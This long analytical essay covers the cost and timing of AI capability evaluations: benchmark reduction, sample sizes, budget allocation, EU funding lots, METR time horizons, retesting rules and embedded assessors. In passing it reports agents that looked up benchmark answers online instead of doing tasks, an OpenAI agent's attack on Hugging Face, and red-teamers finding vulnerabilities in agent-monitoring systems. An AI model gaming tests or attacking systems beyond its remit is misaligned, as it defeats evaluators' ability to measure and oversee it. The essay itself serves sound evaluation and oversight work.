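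Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's ranking depended heavily on which groups of questions it included. Dropping whole groups to save money was therefore a bad idea, but dropping questions within each group did little harm. Even the complete HELM couldn't reliably separate models ranked next to each other. In simulations with different groups of questions, the top two models swapped places 22% of the time. A quarter of the computing was enough to separate models two places apart with an average error rate below 5%.

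### Why a good ranking can come with a bad score

Ndzomga tested whether reduced benchmarks still worked for agents whose results weren't used to choose the tasks, including agents with unfamiliar scaffolds and agents that arrived later. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. In the test where ranking was hardest, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. Predictions of the agents' scores deteriorated much more. The share of the variation in scores that they explained fell from 90% to 54%, and on the web-browsing tasks with unfamiliar scaffolds they were less accurate than predicting the average score for every agent.

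This could happen on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, where 40 are of middling difficulty and no agent has yet passed the other 60. The evaluator runs only the 40 and multiplies the share passed by 0.4 to estimate the full score. The estimates are exact for two older agents that pass 24 and 20 of the 40, because they would fail the other 60 and score 24% and 20% on the full benchmark. A new agent passes 28 of the 40 and would also pass 20 of the other 60. The reduced test correctly ranks it first but estimates its score at 28%, when its full score would be 48%.

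An office manager choosing between the three agents would lose nothing, but a release committee with a 30% threshold would release a model far above it. The discarded tasks were the hardest, and those are often the most important for safety.

Ndzomga says the method is unsuitable for measuring an agent's absolute capability, and that a large jump in ability calls for running the full benchmark. Ndzomga also argues that absolute scores deserve little trust anyway, because benchmark tasks are seldom representative and graders make mistakes. In TAU-bench's original form, for example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. An error that inflates every score in the same way leaves the ranking intact, which is a good reason to prefer rankings when a ranking is all the user needs. For the committee, an unrepresentative selection of tasks would only add another error to those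 already in the score.

If the committee can't afford the full benchmark, it should pick tasks at random. A random 95 of the 300 web-browsing tasks would give a margin of about ±10 points at a score of 50%, and no group of tasks would be systematically missing. Random selection is riskier for rankings. In Ndzomga's tests, an unlucky draw could lower the rank correlation to 0.54.

The middling-difficulty method also requires five to ten agents to complete the whole benchmark before anyone knows which tasks to keep, and about 15 before the selection is stable. On the web-browsing benchmark, ten full runs would cost about $2,760 at the median price, and the method would save about $189 on each later agent. An operator who paid for those runs only to choose the tasks would have to test 15 more agents to recover the money. If others have already published task-by-task results, the operator can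 start saving immediately.

### Work with no sample size

Some safety work, such as METR's investigation of the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July, can't be priced per run. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total, and that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

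That is at most 18 person-days on site. At an invented rate of $2,000 a day, they would cost $36,000, almost as much as the leaderboard's 21,730 runs. The investigators also needed time for analysis and writing. METR's donors have to cover such costs if the company under investigation doesn't. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly for investigating incidents.

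Twelve days on site wouldn't have halved any margin of error, because the investigators were trying to explain one event. Spending longer on a search for unknown weaknesses doesn't halve a margin of error either. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. An organisation that wants work like this should set money aside for it before dividing the rest among tests with a sample size. Otherwise it will tend to spend the whole budget on those tests, since one more run always makes an estimate slightly more precise.

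### A worked portfolio

An evaluation portfolio is the whole set of evaluations an organisation pays for, with the effort given to each. In this invented one, a developer wants three results at 95% confidence:

| Use case | Expected rate | Target | Price per run | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to release a model with hacking skills | 20% of tasks completed | ±5 points | $200 | 246 | $49,200 |
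| Bound a rare failure in a chatbot | Close to zero | At most 0.1% | $0.50 | About 3,000, with no failures | $1,500 |
| Follow the trend in coding ability | 50% of tasks completed | ±10 points | $20 | 97 | $1,940 |

The first and third rows use the sample-size formula, and the second uses the rule of three. The calculation assumes one run on each task and a perfect grader. (The release committee in the earlier example needed 385 tasks because it allowed for uncertain grading.)

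The hacking test takes 93% of the total of $52,640. The chatbot test has the tightest target but is the cheapest, because each run costs only 50 cents. If the developer accepted ±10 points for the hacking test, that test would need 62 runs and the total would fall to $15,840.

Suppose the threshold for restricting the model is a 30% success rate. If the model fails all of the first 60 hacking runs, the upper bound on its success rate is about 5%, far below the threshold. The developer has spent $12,000 and can save the other $37,200. It could have stopped even earlier, after 20 runs costing $4,000. A model with a true success rate of 30% has only a 4% chance of failing nine runs in a row, and less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing 20 in a row.

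But the developer expected a success rate of 20%, and a model with that rate would fail all 60 runs only about once in 650,000 sets of 60. Either the forecast was badly wrong or the model can do more than the test shows. So before releasing the model, the developer should spend part of the $37,200 on finding out why it failed, rather than on more runs of the same test.

If the model succeeded in 12 of the first 60 runs, its score would be 20%, give or take ten points. The upper end of that range is at the threshold, so the developer would have good reason to continue the runs.

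### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer has $20,000 left for the hacking and coding tests after paying for the chatbot test. Each test has a price per run c, a number of runs n, and a single-run standard deviation σ = √(p(1−p)). The developer also gives each test a weight w. A weight of 5 for hacking and 1 for coding means a one-point error in the hacking score is as bad as a five-point error in the coding score.

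The variance of each score is σ²/n, so the developer wants to minimise the sum of w²σ²/n without going over budget. One more run reduces a test's term in the sum by about w²σ²/n² and costs c. In the best division, the last dollar spent on each test brings the same reduction, because otherwise moving a dollar from one test to the other would help. So w²σ²/(cn²) must be equal for all the tests, which gives:

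n ∝ wσ/√c

A test that costs four times as much per run therefore gets half as many runs, but twice as much money.

Here σ is 0.4 for hacking and 0.5 for coding. With equal weights, dividing each σ by the square root of the cost per run gives 0.4/√200 ≈ 0.028 for hacking and 0.5/√20 ≈ 0.112 for coding, so the developer should buy about four coding runs for each hacking run. One hacking run and its matching coding runs cost about $279 together, so $20,000 buys roughly 72 such sets.

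| Division of $20,000 | Hacking runs | Coding runs | Hacking margin | Coding margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 50 | 500 | ±11.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| Equal weights | 72 | 283 | ±9.2 | ±5.8 |
| Weight of 5 on hacking | 93 | 73 | ±8.1 | ±11.5 |
| Everything on hacking | 100 | 0 | ±7.8 | – |

Even if the developer spent the whole budget on the hacking test, its margin of error would still be wider than ±5 points. Changing the weights can't fix that, so the developer would need more money, a cheaper test or a looser target. Raising the hacking weight from 1 to 5 narrows the hacking margin by about one point and doubles the coding margin.

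The weights only have to be roughly right. If the correct weight for hacking is 5 and the developer uses 3, the weighted sum of variances is only 2% above its minimum. If the developer uses 1, the sum is 22% above its minimum. People who disagree about whether one test matters three or five times as much as another can therefore still agree on a budget.

With equal weights and a failure rate of 0.1%, the formula would have allocated only about 113 runs to the chatbot test, and 113 runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of nearly 3% on the failure rate. The formula measures errors in percentage points, so a one-point error counts as small even when it is ten times the rate the developer wants to rule out. The developer therefore had to set aside the 3,000 chatbot runs first.

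### Where the weights come from

An organisation that ranks its use cases by harm would take the weights from its harm ratings, but it would first have to convert ratings such as "high" and "medium" into numbers. The weight w should be the square root of the relative damage. If the same error would do 100 times as much damage in the hacking test as in the coding test, the hacking test's weight should be 10, and the developer would then do about 96 hacking runs and 38 coding runs.

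A developer that budgets by the value of information doesn't use fixed weights, because the value of another run depends on the results so far. It would spend most of the money on hacking runs while the hacking score was near 30%, but would stop funding them after 20 straight failures unless it doubted the test. It would spend money on the coding trend only if someone would act differently on learning that the score was 40% rather than 60%. After 20 hacking runs and 97 coding runs, the developer would still have about $14,000, which it wouldn't have to spend.

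Under the statistical approach, the targets replace the weights. The developer could do the 97 coding runs needed to reach ±10 points and spend the rest of the budget on about 90 hacking runs, which would give ±8.3. This is better than turning the targets into weights of 2 and 1, because the formula would then allocate about 165 runs to coding. That would make the coding score more precise than its target requires, while the hacking score would still miss its target.

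A regulator that applies proportionality would include burdens such as staff time and exposed secrets in c, as well as money. If it valued those burdens at $600 per hacking run, the effective price of a run would rise from $200 to $800, and the number of hacking runs for each coding run would halve. If the regulator has already ruled out a test as unnecessary, a high harm weight doesn't justify running it.

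Evaluators who mainly fear missing a hidden ability would set aside part of the budget before dividing the rest. If they spent $5,000 on better tools and longer trial runs, the remaining $15,000 would buy about 70 hacking runs and 55 coding runs, with a weight of 5 on hacking. The hacking margin would widen from ±8.1 to ±9.4 points. Losing those 1.3 points of precision is worthwhile for a new hacking test, where the extra work could reveal an error as large as the 25 points in the earlier token-budget example, but not for a test like HealthBench, where scores levelled off within the usual budget.

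### How the European AI Office divided its money

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9.08 million. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists how the office divided it:

| Lot | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | 20% |
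| Cyberattacks | €2 million | 22% |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Social risks such as discrimination | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

(licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the call, puts the estimated value at €9.33 million, so the final amounts may differ a little.)

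The shares may reflect the cost and variability of the tests as well as the office's weights. Under the allocation formula, spending on a test is proportional to wσ√c, so a risk can get more money just because its tests are expensive. Cyberattacks get 1.7 times the share of manipulation, but if a cyber test cost nine times as much per run and the two varied equally, that split would imply that cyberattacks had only about half the weight of manipulation.

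Much of the money also pays for work done before anyone chooses a sample size. In the European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, each of the five risk lots includes workshops to produce risk scenarios and thresholds, new tests that the Commission will keep private, a standard procedure for assessing risks, and briefings on new developments. Contractors also have to provide red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. The sixth lot covers software for testing agents on many kinds of benchmark, so the other contractors don't each have to build their own.

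A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the first lot. The consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio will develop the biological tests, and it has already won a similar contract from the US government's testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). Two governments are therefore paying the same organisation for closely related work, and each could save money if the contracts let SecureBio reuse what the other has paid for.

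### Sharing results

According to a Hugging Face post, a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark. Each publishes only a single accuracy figure, which the next team can't build on. The post claims that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined.

That is doubtful for agent benchmarks, where using a result twice halves the cost and Ndzomga's method already removes 44–70% of the tasks. It is more plausible for benchmarks like MLE-Bench, which nobody has found a general way to shrink. Shrinking a benchmark also depends on reusing results, because an evaluator needs other people's results for each task to know which tasks to drop.

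Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one plain file with a row for every agent and task, giving the outcome, the model, the scaffold and the date. The operators already have this information, so publishing it costs almost nothing. Evaluators could use it in planning to estimate how much scores vary before paying for any runs. The EvalEval Coalition has gone further with Every Eval Ever, a shared format with software that converts records from common testing tools into it, including the tool AISI developed.

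Evaluators can find mistakes in full logs that they would miss in scores alone. Kapoor and colleagues published logs containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. When they examined some of these logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the tasks. They also found, after paying for the runs, that one scaffold for TAU-bench included examples from the test itself, and they had to throw those results out. Other evaluators who read the logs can avoid paying for runs with the same flaw.

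Shared software may save even more money than shared results. Setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week before Kapoor and colleagues built their software, which they say cut the work to hours. At the invented rate of $2,000 a day, a five-day week costs $10,000, many times the median price of running any benchmark in the leaderboard table.

A shared result is useful only to someone with the same model, scaffold and settings, and only until it expires. Matching the model's name may not be enough, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies change the model behind a name without telling anyone. Sharing safety tests also carries risks, since developers may train on published tasks, deliberately or not, and a log of a successful attack could help a criminal. The Commission wants private tests, presumably for reasons like these. Evaluators could still publish which numbered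 tasks each model passed, with the date, token budget and price, while keeping the tasks and logs private. Outsiders couldn't check whether the tasks were any good, but other evaluators with access to the same private tests could avoid paying for the same runs.

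## How often measurements must be repeated

Evaluators can reuse each other's results only while those results describe the models people care about, which may not be long. In January 2026, the best model on METR's software tests was Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. That month, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would handle 24-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of the year, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By early March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low.

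Results can go out of date even without a new model, because an existing model can do more with new tools or a larger token budget. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger budget increased the length of tasks the best models could complete from 2 hours to 14. If ability doubles every four months, that increase equals about 11 months of progress.

Tests also become saturated over time, which means the leading models all score near the highest mark they can realistically reach. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so models can't score much higher without cheating. Running MMLU more often would measure each score more precisely, but it would no longer show which model is better.

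Sometimes a whole method stops working. METR used to run a trial that compared how fast programmers worked with and without AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some programmers now refuse to take part or hold back certain tasks because they expect AI to speed up that work. The trial therefore probably understates how much AI helps.

### Precision and shelf life

Each record in the catalogue of use cases has an expiry date. For a capability that is growing towards a threshold, an evaluator can calculate one. If the capability is now at H, the threshold is L and the capability doubles every D months, the time left is:

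T = D × log₂(L/H)

Suppose a model can complete 4-hour tasks and the threshold is 32 hours. That is three doublings away, or 12 months if each takes four months. The estimate changes a lot if either input is wrong:

| True current level | Doubling time | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 months | 12 months |
| 8 hours | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 hours | 2 months | 6 months |
| 8 hours | 2 months | 4 months |

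Underestimating the current level by half means the threshold arrives one doubling time earlier than predicted, however far away it is. Underestimating the growth rate by half means the threshold arrives in half the predicted time. The growth rate therefore matters more when the threshold is predicted to be more than two doublings away, and the current level matters more when it is closer.

A cautious evaluator would plan for the last row. If a new test takes two weeks and new safeguards take six, the evaluator should test again after two months, even though the best estimate was 12 months.

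The growth rate is uncertain. A reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Three doublings would take between 11 and 15 months. But that assumes steady exponential growth, and the reanalysis finds that the data fit other growth curves too.

An evaluator with a fixed yearly budget can buy one precise test or several rough ones. Suppose one test using the whole budget would measure the level to within about 20%, or 0.26 doublings. Dividing the money among m tests multiplies the error of each by √m, but gives models less time to improve before the next. With a doubling time of four months, these are the two errors just before a new test, measured in doublings:

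| Tests a year | Measurement error | Growth since last test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 3.00 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| 52 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 1.95 |

Anything from four to 12 tests a year works about equally well, but a single precise test a year is much worse. If the doubling time fell to two months, the best number would rise from eight to about 13. The calculation leaves out the fixed cost of setting up each test, which would lower the best number. It also assumes that people use the latest result without adjusting it for growth since the test. They could extrapolate, but only as reliably as they know the growth rate.

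### Why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish tasks they can do several times faster than people.

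For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the threshold were 32 hours, the model could have been 11 months short of it or well past it.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was imprecise because METR had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Its longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR had little evidence about the limit of the model's ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20.

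A rough calculation gives an interval about as wide as METR's. Only 31 tasks in the set took eight hours or more, and a success rate near 50% on 31 tasks has a margin of error of ±18 percentage points. If success falls by ten points each time the task length doubles (an invented figure), that margin equals 1.8 doublings either way, or about 3.5 in all. METR's interval was lopsided, though, extending about 1.2 doublings below the 12-hour estimate and 2.5 above it, where there were hardly any tasks.

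Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so repeated runs gave new information only about the rest.

METR had tried to prevent the problem by enlarging the set in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the others. If those times are all too high or all too low, more runs won't correct the error.

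As the tasks ran out, choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models (METR, 2026). In May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### METR's newer measures

METR revised its tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes these changes, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new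 AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In July, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best model gained about 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older ones turned out to be noise. A measure like this has no maximum score, but it needs precise timing to detect such small gains.

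It is still unclear how well time horizons measured on benchmarks predict performance on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of task that AI can handle inside companies, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports the first claim. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% time horizon of around three hours or less, whereas METR had estimated 12 hours for a model from February on tidier tasks. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a committee that sets a threshold of 32 hours should specify which kind of task it means, since models may reach the threshold on benchmarks long before they reach it on real work.

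### Rules for testing again

The company policies and the EU Code described earlier contain five kinds of retesting rule, each with a weakness:

| Rule | Current example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Anthropic reports on the risks of its public models every three to six months | Models may improve a lot between dates |
| Jump in capability | Google repeats its full assessment after a material gain that could undermine its safety case | A saturated test can't show the jump |
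| More computing power | Under the Code, a provider can choose an amount of training as a trigger for lighter tests | Models can improve for other reasons |
| Change in deployment | A provider can also choose new tools or more users as a trigger | Small changes may add up unnoticed |
| Incident | The Code treats serious incidents and near misses as grounds for a deeper assessment | The harm may already have happened |

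Outsiders can most easily check whether a developer has kept to fixed dates. But a report can already be out of date when it is published. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

A rule that bases retesting on training compute can miss progress that comes from other sources. This weakness is particularly relevant now because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Suppose a developer's training compute doubles every six months, and it retests after each doubling. If ability doubles every four months, it doubles 1.5 times between tests. If better research methods cut the doubling time to two months, ability doubles three times between tests, but the rule doesn't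 require any extra tests.

Rules based on public release can miss models a company uses only internally. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release isn't enough. A developer should therefore treat the first internal use of a new model as a change in deployment.

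The safest policy is to combine the rules. The shelf-life calculation gives the latest acceptable date for repeating a measurement, and a jump, a new use or an incident can bring that date forward. The developer should also recalculate the date whenever its rate of progress changes. Anthropic already has a threshold for such a change, but uses it to judge risk, not to schedule tests. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic would meet the threshold if it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI was a plausible cause of the increase.

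### Different developers, different timetables

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to the report as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

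The main public evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate is about their own work, so it doesn't contradict the 1.9 figure, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to retest.

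If ability had been doubling every four months before the speed-up, the 12 months in the earlier example would shrink to six, or to anywhere from four to nine given METR's uncertainty. (The four-month figure comes from a different measure, which may already include some of the acceleration.)

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to the news site Decrypt. The two companies used different indexes, which may explain some of the difference. But if both are right, a six-monthly test would be frequent enough for Google in the example and only just in time for Anthropic, leaving no time to install safeguards.

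A regulator could instead require a new test after each expected doubling. In the example, a developer at the old pace would test every four months, and a developer at twice that pace would test every two months. The interval could also vary by subject. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

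This arrangement needs an honest estimate of each developer's pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the company's acceleration. A developer that underestimates its pace would test too rarely, which is a reason to have someone else check the estimate.

### Embedded assessors

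Embedded assessors could do the checking. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The EU's AI Office is also looking into embedding assessors.

These arrangements are too new to judge by their results. The closest precedent is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's pace, which was a separate project. METR saw scores for unreleased models and data on training efficiency, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it learned more. A release test wouldn't have produced this information, because it measures what one finished model can do.

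If ability doubles every two months, models' ability would also have more than doubled during the eleven-week study. Assessors who stay can update their findings and ask for a new test when they see a model improving in training.

Such work is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds that the details could show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment, whereas they could have checked a benchmark score themselves.

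Embedding assessors is expensive too. At the invented rate of $2,000 per person per day, six people working 230 days a year would cost about $2.8 million, enough for 56 of the 246-run hacking tests in the earlier portfolio, or about one a week. Embedded assessors are worth the cost if they find things that weekly tests would miss, such as an untested internal model or a plan to use one in a new way.

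Embedded assessors still need tests, because much of METR's public case relies on benchmark scores. Their work can also produce many documents but little that outsiders can measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey. An embedded assessor could verify that the survey took place and read the answers, which would still be opinions.

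### A stated role for each measure

If METR's staff help assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, the public will depend even more on one organisation. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on AI progress up to August 12, 2026. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems, and 52 of its 71 main quantitative results come from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so one mistake could affect many of them. Costa attributes the problem to the lack of a comparable programme elsewhere and doesn't blame METR.

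Only seven of the 62 systems have both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 systems with released weights has a time horizon. Anyone basing a retesting rule on training compute therefore has little public data for choosing the threshold.

Costa's remedy is a portfolio in which each measure has a stated role and no single number sums up progress. Some of the roles are:

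| Measure | Role | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Show what resources went into a model | Isn't itself a capability |
| Scores at several token budgets | Show how ability grows with spending | Depend on the tools and prompts |
| Success by task length and attempt | Show how reliable an agent is | Needs many runs and tasks |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Inform safety decisions | May not follow general progress |
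| Field experiments | Show effects on real work | Hard to attribute to one model |

An evaluation's role helps determine where precision matters. A test for dangerous capabilities needs high precision near the threshold, but a trend measure can be rougher as long as its errors stay the same over time, because a constant error doesn't change the growth rate. One researcher conducted the audit on a selected sample, so its percentages describe that sample, not all AI systems.

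### Retiring, replacing and adding tests

A new version of a test can easily change the measured trend even when models are improving no faster. Costa compared seven models' results on METR's old and new task sets. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Joining the two series would make a doubling time of five months appear to drop to about four.

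Organisations should therefore keep the old test running until they have given both versions to the same models. Those models should range from weak to strong, because a group with similar scores can't show whether the scale has stretched. Seven models are too few, as Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31 if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Running each of the 228 tasks six times on every model would take about 42,000 runs. Running each task once would take about 7,000, which is probably the better choice because repeated runs add little here.

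The comparison group should include models with published weights, as Costa recommends. Companies can withdraw or change their older models, but anyone can keep a copy of published weights and run it again years later.

An organisation should decide in advance when to retire a test. It could retire one when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart, or when the top of the interval is more than twice the estimate. For Opus 4.6 the top was 5.5 times the estimate, so the second rule would have retired the test. A retired test can still have a smaller role. For example, a firm could use MMLU, which no longer separates the leading models, to check whether a cheaper version of a model has lost general knowledge.

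Corrections need the same care as replacements. If METR had applied its March correction only to new models, those models would have looked up to 20% weaker because of the correction alone. An organisation should recalculate every earlier result, date the change and keep the old figures available.

New tests have to be ready before the old ones saturate, and preparing them is becoming more expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, having one person complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. One attempt at each of thirty such tasks would cost $240,000, if METR could find experienced programmers willing to give up a month. Raising the longest task from 30 hours to 160 would add 2.4 doublings to the test's range. The added range would last almost ten months if ability doubled every four months, and less than five if it doubled every two.
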